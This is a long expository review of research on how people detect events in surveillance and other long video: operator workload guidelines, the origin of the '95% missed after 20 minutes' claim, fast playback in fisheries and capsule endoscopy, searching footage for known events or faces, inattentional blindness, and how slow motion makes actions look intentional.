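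Grouping similar scenes can also help people search. Tatler (2021), in *Searching in CCTV*, timed how long people took to find a particular scene among 27 still images from police cameras in a Scottish city. They were faster when scenes of the same type were next to each other, although people who had not been told about the grouping benefited only if there were gaps between the images. Guidelines often recommend arranging screens by location instead, but Tatler cites two earlier studies that found no benefit from this. People in his study were only asked to find a scene, so the results do not show whether they would notice an unexpected event in it.

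### What the guidelines recommend

The recommended limit on screens or pictures depends on the operator's task. Schreibers and colleagues describe guidance by Wood and Clarke, who had run field experiments on roads and railways. An operator who must detect targets reliably should have one active screen, with the others blank until an alarm or event activates them. For general surveillance, the limit is nine pictures if they show a lot of movement and 16 if they show little.

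Other bodies give similar numbers. The American Public Transportation Association sets a maximum of ten screens for one operator, and fewer if there is a lot of activity or detail to follow. The European standard for security cameras and other sources put the limit at 16 or below. According to Schreibers and colleagues, the US Federal Highway Administration's view is that there are no definitive guidelines, but that limiting the number of monitors seems prudent.

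The evidence for these limits is thin. Tatler traces the figures of nine and 16 to the 1973 prison experiment and to the confidence of the operators whom Wallace and colleagues questioned. I suspect the figures reflect the displays that Tickner and Poulton happened to use as much as any limit of human attention. They compared displays of four, nine and 16 screens, all square grids, so their results cannot show what would have happened with 12 or 20. Viewers of 16 quiet screens missed so little that they may have been well below their limit. For busy screens, the case for stopping at nine depends partly on the detection rate that the later accounts dispute.

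Some separate evidence supports showing one picture at a time. In a trial that Schreibers and colleagues describe, ten traffic operators detected objects on the hard shoulder more reliably, though somewhat more slowly, when they checked single images than when they checked four on one screen. The reviewers call the work by Wood and his colleagues the only source of useful field experiments, and consider it too limited to generalise from. They complain that reports of experiments often omit screen size and viewing distance. All the research they found used analogue equipment. *Human Factors Guidelines*, from the same Dutch project, calls such guidance scarce.

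Many control rooms exceed the limits. Tatler cites a study of 14 control rooms in which every operator was responsible for at least 20 cameras.

Recommendations about working time vary even more. According to Schreibers and colleagues, Wood and Clarke write that operators stay more attentive if they work for 20 minutes and then rest for five. When operators checked level crossings, detection was more likely to stay high if an inspection lasted less than five minutes. But Wood and Clarke also mention sources that allow three continuous hours of general surveillance and six hours in a day. Another guideline suggests a break of five to ten minutes after 50 to 60 minutes of work, which Schreibers and colleagues think comes from general health rules for working at a screen. Some of this variation is reasonable because the tasks differ, but there is no agreed point at which an operator becomes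 unreliable.

### The claim that operators miss 95% of activity

A widely repeated claim is that after about 20 minutes, operators miss up to 95% of the activity on their screens. None of the experiments with footage described here found a loss of that size. The figure's origin is unclear. A possible early source is a guide to school security that Green wrote for the US Justice Department in 1999, but the guide would not be experimental evidence for the figure. Supporting the claim would require an experiment that counted the events on screen and the events operators missed, both before and after 20 minutes.

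The 20-minute figure resembles a real finding. Donald notes that most vigilance research puts the decline at 20 to 35 minutes. But the average fall in the older laboratory studies was around ten percentage points, far too small to leave viewers missing 95%. She also cites a 2001 item from Security Park, which claimed that operators' attention drifts after 15 minutes. She calls this evidence anecdotal and points out that it has not been linked to detection. The claim about missed events could easily have come from combining the claim about drifting attention with the laboratory result about timing, but this is a guess.

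The 90-minute test can be used to check whether the figure could be typical. If the participants had detected every target in the first 20 minutes and only 5% afterwards, they would have detected about 26% overall, assuming the targets were evenly spread. They actually detected 50%, and the specialists did better towards the end. Because the figure is worded as "up to", it could still be true of an exceptionally bad viewer, but then it doesn't show how much operators usually miss.

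"Activity" is also the wrong thing to count, because most activity on a security camera is harmless and a good operator ignores it. An operator with a hundred cameras misses nearly all the activity on them from the start, because she can look at only a few at a time. Stainer and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators in a Scottish control room, who spent over 90% of their time looking at a single monitor that showed whichever camera they selected. They could have missed 95% of the activity in the city without being tired or missing any crimes.

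### Missing targets from the first minute

Decline over a session may account for only a small part of what viewers miss, whereas in the 95% claim, the misses are due to the passage of time. Suppose a viewer detects 55% of targets at the start of a session and 45% at the end, a drop of ten percentage points, which is about the laboratory average. If the decline is steady, she detects 50% overall, as participants did in the 90-minute test, and misses 50 out of every 100 targets. If she had kept detecting targets at her starting rate, she would still have missed 45.

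If she fell from 65% to 35% instead, the decline would account for 15 of the 50 misses. She would have to start above 75% and end below 25% for the decline to account for more than half. These starting rates are hypothetical, but the full group of 42 operators showed no decline, so a fall this steep seems unlikely to have been typical.

Viewers can miss many mistakes even when they are looking for them. Hillstrom and colleagues describe an experiment in which Levin and Simons asked people to report every continuity error they could find in film clips, such as a scarf that an actor wears in one shot but not in the next. Participants found about 22% of the errors. Their difficulty was noticing the changes, not sustaining effort for hours.

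On this point, the footage tests conflict most with the laboratory work. In the classic vigilance experiments, people detected most signals early on, so a later decline was easy to see. In the 90-minute footage test, people had to recognise behaviour that could look different each time, and they missed half of it overall. This difficulty may also explain why scores sometimes rose, because viewers who are unsure at first what to look for have more room to improve.

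The detection rate on a real shift may be even lower, because an operator may wait days for a target. None of these tests measured how much worse viewers do when targets are that rare.

Rest breaks can help with the loss that builds up during a session. They would do little for a viewer who does not recognise a theft when she sees one, or who is looking at another screen when it happens. She would need to know the place and its normal routines, as the experienced guards did inside the prison, or have fewer things to watch at once.

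## Experiments with faster playback

Unlike someone watching live cameras, a reviewer can speed up a recording. At four times normal speed, she can watch an hour of footage in 15 minutes without pausing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more targets she misses at the higher speed.

### What acceleration does to an event

At playback speed s, an event that lasts t seconds stays on screen for t/s seconds. Most players also skip frames. If the camera records and the player displays 25 frames a second, the viewer sees one frame in 16 at 16× speed. Events also arrive 16 times as often.

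Suppose a camera films someone lifting a bag from a chair, which takes two seconds, and that something worth a closer look happens every two minutes:

| Speed | Event on screen | Frames of it shown | Time between events | Footage that passes in one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 s | 50 | 120 s | 1 s |
| 4× | 0.5 s | 12 or 13 | 30 s | 4 s |
| 16× | 0.125 s | 3 or 4 | 7.5 s | 16 s |

A reviewer watching at 16× who takes one second to react has to go back 16 seconds in the recording to find what she saw. Some short events never appear, because the frames she sees are 0.64 seconds apart in the recording. A half-second event has about a 22% chance of falling between two of them.

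Skipping frames also makes people on screen seem to jump from place to place instead of walking. *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Kurzhals, 2012) explains that these jumps worsen change blindness, the failure to notice even large changes in a scene. It also cites earlier work suggesting that viewers notice criminal behaviour much less readily in time-lapse recordings than at normal speed.

Faster playback might also help, because it shortens the session and leaves less time for boredom. But in some laboratory tasks, viewers lost more sensitivity when events came quickly, so the overall effect is hard to predict. No CCTV experiment seems to have measured how much people miss when they watch the same footage at different speeds. The closest test used footage from fishing boats.

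### Fishing boats at 4×, 8× and 16×

Stahl and Carnes compared three playback speeds in *Detection Accuracy in the Hawaiʻi Longline Electronic Monitoring Program* (2020), a study for NOAA, the US agency that manages ocean fisheries. A longline boat puts out a line with more than 2,000 baited hooks, then takes about 12 hours to haul it in. Two cameras film the deck and the rail. Three reviewers, who had all worked as observers on such boats, counted every fish and protected animal they saw in the footage. They could pause or slow the video once they noticed something. Stahl and Carnes judged the reviewers' counts against a separate count made by an observer on board.

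At 16× speed, a hook came up about once a second. Stahl and Carnes did not test higher speeds because the video skipped and some catches never appeared on screen.

The percentages below, calculated from the totals, are the reviewers' counts as a share of the observers'. "Discarded" includes protected animals and catches that reviewers could not identify.

| Catch | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
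| Kept, all reviewers | 103% | 102% | 101% |
| Discarded, reviewer 1 | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| Discarded, reviewer 2 | 60% | 72% | 39% |
| Discarded, reviewer 3 | 85% | 92% | 83% |
| Discarded, all reviewers | 79% | 82% | 69% |

Playback speed made almost no difference to how well reviewers found fish that the crew kept. These fish are large and take time to handle, so they stay in view. Crews often shake or cut unwanted fish off the line before they reach the deck, and the only sign may be a change in a fisherman's hand movements. All three reviewers found their smallest share of discarded catch at 16×, although reviewer 3 did almost as well at that speed as at 4×.

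These percentages compare total counts without matching individual fish, so they are not quite detection rates. Observers also miss fish. On one trip, each of the three reviewers counted at least 20 more tuna than the observer did.

The comparison between speeds is weaker than it looks in the table. All three reviewers watched the same 30 hauls at 8×, but the 4× and 16× figures come from different mixtures of trips. Stahl and Carnes had planned for two reviewers to watch each of the other trips, one at 4× and one at 16×, but the contractor did not finish the work. Boats differ in how they handle discarded fish, and Stahl and Carnes write that the variation between trips and reviewers may be greater than the variation between speeds. They draw no firm conclusion about the best speed for counting fish, but a public summary from NOAA Fisheries calls 8× optimal, 4× too slow for reviewers to stay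 focused and 16× too fast to catch everything. The results are consistent with NOAA's view but are not enough to establish it.

Reviewers missed a leatherback turtle and a Risso's dolphin, both at 4×, the slowest speed. In each case, the crew had stopped hauling to free the animal. The stop was visible in the sensor data, but the reviewers apparently took it for a pause to fix the gear and skipped ahead, although their instructions told them to watch everything while gear was in the water. Stahl and Carnes think the reviewers were rushing because 4× felt slow. Two cases are too few to show that slow playback causes skipping, but reviewers may not always keep to their assigned speed.

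At 16×, reviewers detected 15 turtles and missed none. Stahl and Carnes still advise against that speed where protected animals are a priority. Crews had generally brought the turtles alongside or on board to remove the hook, which kept the animals in view, whereas an animal that breaks free may appear only briefly. One reviewer at 16× missed an albatross that another had seen at 4×.

They also recommend limiting review to six hours a day, setting weekly instead of daily targets, and running audits to check that reviewers are not skipping footage.

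### Different ways of showing fast video

Kurzhals tested whether a better display could make up for the skipped frames. Twenty-four people watched two surveillance clips, one of a car park at 20× speed and one of a busy street at 10×, and could not pause them. They had to press a buzzer whenever they saw a small cartoon figure, which Kurzhals had inserted 13 times in the first clip and 8 times in the second. Most people could not have reacted while the figure was still visible, so presses up to two seconds after it disappeared also counted.

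Everyone saw both clips in four versions. The first skipped frames, as an ordinary player does. The second blended the skipped frames into the visible ones, which blurred anything that moved. The third added object trails, faint copies of each moving object at its other recent positions. The fourth added arrows showing where each object would go next and bright tails showing where it had been.

Kurzhals scored each person by combining the share of figures they found with the share of their presses that were correct. At 20×, people did significantly better with frame-skipping or object trails than with blending or arrows. Frame-skipping and trails did not differ significantly. At 10×, the only significant difference was that people did better with frame-skipping than with blending.

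Blending was probably even worse than its scores indicate, because some participants who saw that version late had learned where the figure tended to appear and could guess. The arrows and object trails sometimes covered or distracted from the figure, but people liked them for following movement. When participants compared the displays in pairs for this purpose, arrows received 91 of a possible 144 points, frame-skipping 86.5, object trails 59 and blending 51.5. *Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2012), the published version of the study, calls it surprising that frame-skipping did reasonably well for both finding objects and following them.

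The study does not show how much speed alone matters, because each clip was shown at only one speed and the street was busier than the car park. In a pilot with four people, the car-park clip ran at 16× and scores were mostly close to 100% with every display. Kurzhals then raised the speed to 20× but also placed extra figures where they were harder to spot, so any later drop in scores could have come from either change.

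People can evidently find a figure they know at these speeds, at least for a minute or two and when the figure appears about every four seconds, as it did in the car-park clip.

Video libraries use much higher speeds to help people decide whether a film is worth opening. Kurzhals describes a study by Wildemuth and colleagues, who made fast-forward summaries by keeping only every nth frame. Forty-five people watched summaries at four speeds and did six tasks with each. Speed affected performance on four of the tasks: recognising objects in pictures, recognising actions, and two tests of understanding the gist. The researchers recommended 64× as the default and letting viewers change it. At that speed, a two-second event would get less than one frame on average, so a summary that works well for choosing a film can still leave out the event a reviewer is looking for.

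### Slowing down when more is happening

Fast-forwarding at a constant speed overloads viewers during busy periods and bores them during quiet ones. *Learning a Visual Attention Model for Adaptive Fast-Forward in Video Surveillance*, by Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues, describes an alternative called adaptive fast-forward, in which a program estimates how relevant each frame is and plays the less relevant stretches faster.

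For example, an hour of footage with six busy minutes takes six minutes to watch at a constant 10×. An adaptive player could show the busy part at 2× and the other 54 minutes at 18× in the same total time. A two-second event would then stay on screen for one second in the busy part and 0.11 seconds in the quiet part, compared with 0.2 seconds at a constant 10×. This helps the reviewer if targets occur where the program detects activity, but makes a target harder to spot if it barely changes the picture.

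The simplest programs score frames by how much movement they contain. Another method measures how much new information each frame adds to the previous one. Höferlin and colleagues recorded the eye movements of nine people as they watched outdoor footage, and used the recordings to train a model that predicts which parts of a picture will attract attention. The player runs more slowly when these parts are larger.

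Höferlin and colleagues compared the three methods on four clips: a crowded airport, a quieter airport scene, the same scene with visual noise added, and a night recording. The movement score failed on the noisy clip, and neither older method worked on the night recording. The attention model gave high scores when people were present in the night scene and low scores when nothing was happening. However, the researchers only tested whether the player would slow down at sensible moments, not whether viewers then noticed more.

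Changing speeds can also be hard to judge. *From slow motion to time lapse* reports that, in experiments with short clips, viewers underestimated how much a video had been sped up, and the error grew with the speed. Kurzhals tried showing the speed with a speedometer, a coloured border or stripes like those on a videotape in fast-forward. Participants' ratings of the three did not differ significantly, but many complained that the speedometer distracted them from the scene.

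### Capsule endoscopy

Some doctors routinely review long recordings at high speed. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera that takes pictures as it passes through the bowel. According to *Training in Capsule Endoscopy*, this produces about 8 to 11 hours of footage of the small bowel. The reviewer looks for problems such as bleeding, ulcers and tumours, and the software can show between 5 and 40 images a second, displayed one, two or four at a time.

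European guidelines set a maximum of 10 images a second in single view and 20 when several appear together, with slower reading in the first part of the small bowel. At 10 a second, a lesion that appears in three images is on screen for 0.3 seconds. If the higher limit counts individual images, a reader viewing two side by side at 20 a second has twice as much to look at in the same time per screen as in single view at 10.

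Faster reading seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* cites comparative studies in which higher speeds or showing several images at once slightly but measurably reduced the detection of lesions. *A Study on Video Browsing Strategies*, an experiment on ordinary video, gives weaker support for a limit near 10 frames per second. People identified objects in selected frames shown at 1 to 16 per second. The results suggested a possible limit at 8 to 12, but the differences between speeds were not significant.

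*Clinicians' Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* warns that a reader's fatigue and capacity to concentrate can also affect the results, and recommends protected time for reading. For recordings of the colon, where the capsule moves back and forth, it advises at least 45 to 65 minutes for the first reader and 25 to 35 for a second person who checks the findings. It acknowledges that there is no scientific proof of the best way to read these recordings.

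Software can save time by leaving images out instead of showing them all faster. *New Generation Express View* describes a prospective test of this on 126 patients with suspected bleeding or tumours in the small bowel. Doctors read each recording in full and in a shortened version that the software had selected. The shortened version cut the median reading time from 71 minutes to 13. If the recordings had the usual length of 8 to 11 hours, even the full reading was about seven to nine times faster than real time.

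Measured against the full reading, the short version revealed a significant lesion in 86% of the patients who had one (sensitivity) and correctly showed none in 86% of the patients who didn't (specificity). Where the two readings disagreed, the doctors looked at the video again and agreed on an answer. Sensitivity then rose to 97% and specificity to 100%. This suggests that some of the short version's apparent errors were mistakes in the full reading, even though its reader saw every image.

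The published percentages imply that the full reading found a significant lesion in about six in ten of these patients. The doctors therefore had good reason to expect one, and might be less thorough with a group of patients in which problems are rare. Unlike ordinary fast playback, the software's short version could also leave out the only images of a lesion, and the reader could not then find it by slowing down.

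Other tests have measured how well software recognises lesions by itself. *Small-Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* cites a meta-analysis of 19 retrospective studies with a pooled sensitivity of 98% for bleeding and 95% for ulcers, but says the studies had an elevated risk of bias. These figures do not measure how much a doctor using the software would find, or how long she would take.

### When faster playback is worth it

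The safe playback speed depends on how long the shortest important event lasts and how easy it is to see. If a reviewer needs to see an event for half a second, she can watch at up to 4× when the shortest event lasts two seconds, and up to 20× when it lasts ten. The half second is an assumption, and she would need longer to notice a faint change in a crowded picture than a tuna on an open deck.

Quiet stretches of video are the obvious ones to play faster, provided that a target would visibly interrupt them. But the reviewers thought the stretches with the turtle and the dolphin were quiet because they had misunderstood why the crew had stopped.

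Faster playback is also safer when reviewers can stop the video. The fisheries reviewers could play footage fast to notice that something had happened, then slow down to work out what it was. Slowing down doesn't help with events they failed to notice, and it uses up some of the time saved. According to Stahl and Carnes, a reviewer can get through ten hauls in a typical week at 4×, compared with three at normal speed, or a little over three times as many.

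The more often a reviewer has to stop, the less she gains from a higher speed. Suppose she stops 20 times in an hour of footage, for 30 seconds each time. Reviewing the hour takes her 17.5 minutes at 8× and just under 14 minutes at 16×. Doubling the speed saves about a fifth of her time but halves the time she has to notice each event.

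## Searching for a known event versus watching for anything

A reviewer who knows what she is looking for can skip most of the footage instead of watching all of it at a faster speed.

Suppose a shopkeeper says that someone took a cash box from the back office between two and three in the afternoon. The reviewer can ignore the other 23 hours of the day and every camera except the one outside the office. If the shopkeeper remembers a man in a yellow jacket, the reviewer can also skip people dressed differently, though she will miss the thief if he took the jacket off. She can stop when she finds the man carrying the box. If she reaches three o'clock without finding him, either she missed him or part of the shopkeeper's account is wrong, so she can go back or widen the search. Someone watching for anything suspicious has no such signal to stop or look again.

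### Finding the moment an object vanished

Some questions can be answered with almost no viewing. Suppose a fixed camera films a rack where a woman locked her bicycle at 8:00, and the bicycle was gone at 16:00. Watching all eight hours at 8× speed would take an hour. A reviewer can find the theft faster by jumping to noon. If the bicycle is still there, the theft happened later, so the reviewer jumps to 14:00. If it is gone by then, the reviewer tries 13:00. This method is called bisection, and each look halves the stretch of video that must contain the theft.

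| Looks | Footage left to search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours |
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 28 seconds |

After n looks, the stretch left to search in a recording of length T is T/2ⁿ. At 15 seconds a look, ten looks take two and a half minutes, and the reviewer can then watch the remaining 28 seconds at normal speed. Longer recordings add little work, since 15 looks narrow a week of video to less than 20 seconds.

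Bisection works here because the theft leaves a lasting change. Every later frame shows an empty space, so the reviewer can tell from any single frame whether the theft has happened yet. If a man only crouched by the bicycle for ten seconds, examined the lock and left, the rack would look the same before and after. She could not tell from a noon frame whether to search the morning or the afternoon. A frame would help only if it fell within those ten seconds, and a frame picked at random has a 1 in 2,880 chance of that. She would have to watch the footage unless someone could give her a time.

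The change also has to happen only once. If the owner's brother borrowed the bicycle at 11:30 and returned it at 12:30, the reviewer would see an empty space at noon, search the morning and find him. She would miss the thief, who came at 15:00, because she had ruled out the afternoon. A van blocking the view at noon would cause less trouble, because she would notice it and try another frame.

### What control-room operators respond to

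Operators watching live video also do both kinds of work, searching when somebody calls and looking for trouble unprompted. One London council's control room logged 56,950 calls in 2024, according to London News Online, including 22,000 related to CCTV (about 60 a day) and 3,000 in which the police asked for footage. Staff also took calls about urgent repairs, broken lifts and elderly people's alarms, which could distract them from the cameras. The log doesn't include what operators spotted themselves, so we can't tell from it what share of their work began with a call.

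Keval and Sasse (2010), in *Not the Usual Suspects*, observed and interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers at 13 control rooms. They found too many cameras for too few operators, poor recordings, badly configured equipment, systems that did not work together, and poor communication between the people involved. Earlier researchers had identified the same failures, and control rooms had made no design improvements in a decade. Some of these problems affect prompted searches as much as general watching. For example, a caller's description of a face is little help to an operator if the picture is too poor to show the face.

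Statewatch's *UK: CCTV in practice* describes a study in which researchers shadowed operators in three 24-hour control rooms. About 600 hours of watching led to 45 police deployments and 12 arrests, or one deployment every 13 hours and one arrest every 50. Some of these incidents may have started with a call, so the figures are upper limits on what operators found unprompted, and they are not detection rates.

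Operators who watch without a prompt still choose where to look. Piza and Moton (2023), in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, analysed observations of operators in Newark, New Jersey, to see what affected how long they followed a target and which incidents they reported. They concluded that workplace culture, the operators' own characteristics and the type of area on screen may all influence whom operators watch. For example, an operator who expects trouble outside bars will spend less time looking at offices. She is partly searching for an event she has in mind, even if nobody described one to her.

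### How often footage helps an investigation

In the British murder cases that The Conversation describes, investigators used footage to identify suspects and witnesses, check people's accounts and rule suspects out. They had to request the footage quickly, because systems often recorded over it within seven to ten days.

After the 2011 London riots, police searched more than 200,000 hours of footage and identified 4,000 suspects, according to a BBC report that Davis and colleagues cite. One person watching eight hours a day would need 25,000 working days, or more than a century, to get through it.

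The riots search identified one suspect for every 50 hours of footage, the same ratio as arrests in the three control rooms. This is a coincidence and does not mean the two kinds of watching are equally productive. The riots footage came from places and times where police knew crimes had happened. Identifying a suspect is also different from making an arrest, and officers may have skipped through many of the hours they searched.

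How useful footage is depends largely on who sees it. A small number of officers identified a substantial minority of the rioters, and London's Metropolitan Police later created a pool of about 150 people who were good at identifying suspects. Between May 2013 and October 2015, 143 of them made more than 9,500 identifications from CCTV, and over half of the suspects were charged after police found more evidence. Among 46 members with full records, the average was 58 identifications and the highest was 481. Most of the force's other staff, about 48,000 people, rarely identified anyone, although many may never have looked at the images or known anyone in them.

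Most officers in the pool were identifying people they already knew. Someone who has met the suspect can identify them much more easily, so circulating a clear picture can achieve more than hours of further searching.

### Finding a stranger in a crowd

A reviewer who has never met the suspect has to compare strangers in the video with a photograph. This is difficult even when the target is known. The students in Mileva and Burton's railway-station experiments could pause, rewind and take as long as they liked, but they still often picked out the wrong person when the target was absent.

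Giving viewers three photographs of the target, taken at different times, instead of one raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Sixteen photographs gave about the same gain in a later experiment with different viewers and clips. Sharper footage also helped. A video of the target turning their head worked no better than a still from it. A "wanted" or "missing" poster with a story about the person didn't help either, although viewers had evidently read the stories, since they remembered many of them.

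Mileva and Burton also calculated how well groups of viewers would do by majority vote. It took 19 viewers with one photograph each to do as well as a single viewer with three photographs. With the lower-quality footage, groups larger than three did no better than groups of three, probably because the picture did not contain enough detail.

These experiments also show a weakness of the stopping rule, which saves time only if the reviewer can recognise the target. In about a fifth of trials in the first experiment, viewers picked someone and stopped without watching the rest of the clip, and a third of those picks were wrong.

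Mileva and colleagues found that the benefit of extra photographs may depend on the camera's position. When students watched people from above at a distance of about 20 metres, four photographs were not reliably better than one. With eye-level footage, students found 67% of targets using one photograph and 82% using four, with no increase in false alarms. Students who had one photograph were also more inclined to say the person was absent.

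Viewers do even worse when they cannot rewind. For *Searching for faces in crowd chokepoint videos*, Kramer, Hardy and Ritchie filmed students leaving a lecture theatre through one door, in videos that lasted from 80 seconds to just over three minutes and showed 56 to 88 people. In each of 20 trials, other students looked for one person and could stop the video only to pick someone. The target appeared in half of the trials. The 62 viewers who knew none of the targets and had one passport-style photograph to work from were right in 39% of trials.

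In a second experiment, viewers had either three stills from a recent video of the target or three pictures from her social media accounts:

| Response | One photo | Three recent stills | Three social media photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present: picked the target | 34% | 47% | 31% |
| Target present: picked someone else | 44% | 29% | 42% |
| Target present: picked nobody | 22% | 24% | 27% |
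| Target absent: picked nobody | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Target absent: picked someone | 57% | 33% | 51% |
| Correct overall | 39% | 57% | 40% |

The recent stills helped, but the more varied social media pictures did not. Kramer and colleagues think this was because the stills came from the same term and setting as the crowd videos, so the targets' hair, make-up and clothes were more likely to match.

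The 39% figure comes from a simulation of live searching, so it doesn't measure how accurately someone reviews a recording. Kramer and colleagues contrast their viewers' 34% detection rate with 67% in the railway-station research, where viewers could pause and rewind. But pausing and rewinding may not explain the whole difference, because all the targets at the lecture theatre were young white women in a crowd made up mostly of young white women, which made it unusually easy to pick the wrong person.

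Searching for more people at once is harder. In the crowd test by Davis and colleagues, the detection rate fell from 77% when participants were looking for two people to 59% when they were looking for eight. Police officers found more of the targets than untrained volunteers did. Volunteers who first spent up to 20 minutes discussing the targets' faces and apparent personalities raised somewhat fewer false alarms than those who started immediately.

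### What viewers miss while looking for something else

Looking for the answer to one question can also make a reviewer overlook other events. This is called inattentional blindness, and its best-known demonstration is a short film by the psychologists Simons and Chabris. Two teams of three people pass basketballs while viewers count one team's passes. After about 50 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walks through the game. Näsholm and colleagues report that 46% of the 192 viewers missed the intruder, including 56% of those shown the gorilla and 35% of those shown the woman.

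Expertise gives only limited protection against missing something unexpected. In another experiment, radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules while a picture of a gorilla faded in and out. The radiologists failed to report it 83% of the time, and none of the untrained participants reported it.

Näsholm and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with CCTV. Their participants were 84 soldiers whose duties included monitoring cameras and 87 civilians who had never done so. The researchers asked them to imagine they were guarding an outdoor area and to describe aloud anything that might be a threat. The video showed people shoving each other in an alley, followed by an apparent drug deal and a bicycle theft. Meanwhile, a woman appeared behind the group for nine seconds. In the version shown to half of the participants, she put a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in the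 other version she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder.

Afterwards, 66% of participants failed to report her correctly. They missed the pirate more often (79%) than the woman with the parcel (55%), presumably because a parcel fitted what they were watching for. The soldiers did no better than the civilians. But experienced basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla, so knowing the activity on screen may help more than practice at watching cameras.

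Some participants saw something but could not say what it was, and one described "a man with a saxophone". If any mention of a figure in the background counts as noticing her, the miss rate falls to 39% overall (54% for the pirate and 24% for the parcel).

The length of the video made no reliable difference. Some participants watched for about two minutes and others for 43, but the extra footage showed only an alley with an occasional passer-by. Viewers could have stopped paying close attention and then started again when the group arrived, so this was a weak test of whether long sessions make inattentional blindness worse.

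Before the experiment, 20 other people watched the short version with instructions to look for the parcel or the pirate, and all of them saw it. The woman was therefore easy to see, and the large difference in detection came from what viewers were attending to.

The experiment does not show that open-ended watching avoids the problem. Participants had broad instructions that covered the parcel, yet more than half failed to report it correctly. The drug deal and the theft probably held their attention as much as a narrow question would have. For the same reason, a reviewer who finds one crime may overlook a second in the same shot. Unlike the participants, she can rewind and watch the background, but she first has to think of doing so.

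### When nobody has a question to ask

If someone suspects a particular event, searching for it is usually the better use of a reviewer's time. But police cannot request footage of a theft that nobody has noticed. A witness, a customer's complaint or a stock count may raise the first suspicion. If none does, a reviewer can find the theft in the footage only by watching without a particular event in mind.

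Evidence that such watching is worthwhile comes mainly from crime prevention. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review of 40 years of CCTV research. Crime fell significantly where staff watched the cameras and alerted police to events as they happened, but not where the cameras only recorded. This comparison provides little evidence about how well recordings help police solve crimes afterwards. Live operators can also send help, so watching the recordings later might not have had the same effect.

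In an 11-week experiment in Newark, an operator worked with two patrols that responded to problems seen on camera in 19 areas. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Merging Proactive CCTV Monitoring with Directed Police Patrol* reports that violent crime and disorder fell, but drug offences did not. The areas received more monitoring and more policing at the same time, so the result does not show what watching alone achieved.

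Open-ended watching is more likely to uncover something that happens repeatedly than something that happens once. If a reviewer watches 10% of a shop's footage and notices half of the thefts in that portion, she has a 5% chance of catching any particular theft. If a cashier steals 20 times, the chance that the reviewer notices at least one theft is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real chance would be lower if she did not recognise the cashier's method, because she would then tend to miss every theft for the same reason. Once she notices one theft, she knows the cashier, the till and the method, and can search the rest of the footage for the others.

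## Slow motion and camera position in judgments of intent

After a reviewer finds an event in the footage, someone still has to decide what it shows. If a shop's camera films a man's arm sweeping a bottle off a shelf, everyone who watches the clip will agree that the bottle fell, but they may disagree about whether he meant to knock it over. A court may have to settle the same kind of disagreement in a homicide case. Rob Owen, a law professor, explains in WTTW's *Actions Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds* that intent is one of the things that separate the degrees of homicide.

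In 2009, a Pennsylvania jury convicted John Lewis of first-degree murder for shooting a police officer. The jurors had watched video of the shooting at normal speed and in slow motion. Only two seconds passed between Lewis seeing the officer and firing, according to Tsongas, a trial consultancy. Lewis argued on appeal that slow motion had made the act look drawn-out and deliberate. Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video* reports that prosecutors answered that the jurors had seen both versions and knew how little time had passed. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction.

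The prosecutors assumed that slow motion can't mislead people who have also seen the video at regular speed or who know how much time actually passed. The psychologists Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse tested both assumptions in research published in 2016.

### The shooting experiments

Three of the first four experiments used real surveillance footage of a robber shooting a shop clerk. Some participants watched it at normal speed and others watched it 2.25 times slower. The slow-motion group was more likely to think the robber had planned to kill.

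To estimate the effect on verdicts, the researchers used each group's answers to simulate 1,000 twelve-person juries. Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that 39 of the normal-speed juries and 150 of the slow-motion juries voted unanimously for first-degree murder.

This nearly fourfold increase comes from a much smaller change in individual viewers. If each juror votes for murder with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a unanimous vote is p¹². If 39 juries in 1,000 are unanimous, p is about 76%, and if 150 are, it is about 85%. Slow motion changed the minds of roughly one viewer in eleven, and the unanimity rule magnified the difference. Real jurors can persuade each other, so the simulation is a poor forecast of how many more defendants juries would convict.

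Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds also reduced the effect without eliminating it. The prosecutors' argument was therefore partly right. The experiments cannot show what either gunman intended, so they do not establish that the jury reached the wrong verdict on Lewis.

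Scientific American's *Slo-mo Made Him Do It*, published soon after the research, found no consistent guidelines for using slow-motion video in legal settings.

The remaining experiment used a clip of an illegal helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football, which also looked more intentional in slow motion. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, object that this evidence about sport came from a single clip and online participants with no expertise in the game.

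### Why the actor seems to have had more time

Caruso, Burns and Converse believe slow motion makes viewers feel that the actor had longer to think. They asked participants how much time the robber had to assess the situation before he fired, on a scale from 0 (almost none) to 100 (quite a lot). The average answer was 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion.

*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) tested whether telling viewers the playback speed stops slow motion from making actions look more intentional. In the study, 102 people watched four fouls from a college basketball match, each at normal, half and quarter speed, and some participants also saw a label giving the speed. Participants rated the fouls as more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed. The difference was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, but it also appeared in the 40-person sample that the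 researchers had planned in advance. People who saw the label gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose just as much when the video slowed down, which suggests that viewers were not only miscalculating the time.

Participants who felt that a player had more time also tended to rate the fouls as more intentional (a correlation of 0.57). Their estimates of the action's length in seconds showed no such correlation with intent. A viewer may know that a foul took one second and still feel that the player had time to choose, which would explain why a clock doesn't fully correct the bias. However, participants rated intent and available time together, and may have matched one rating to the other.

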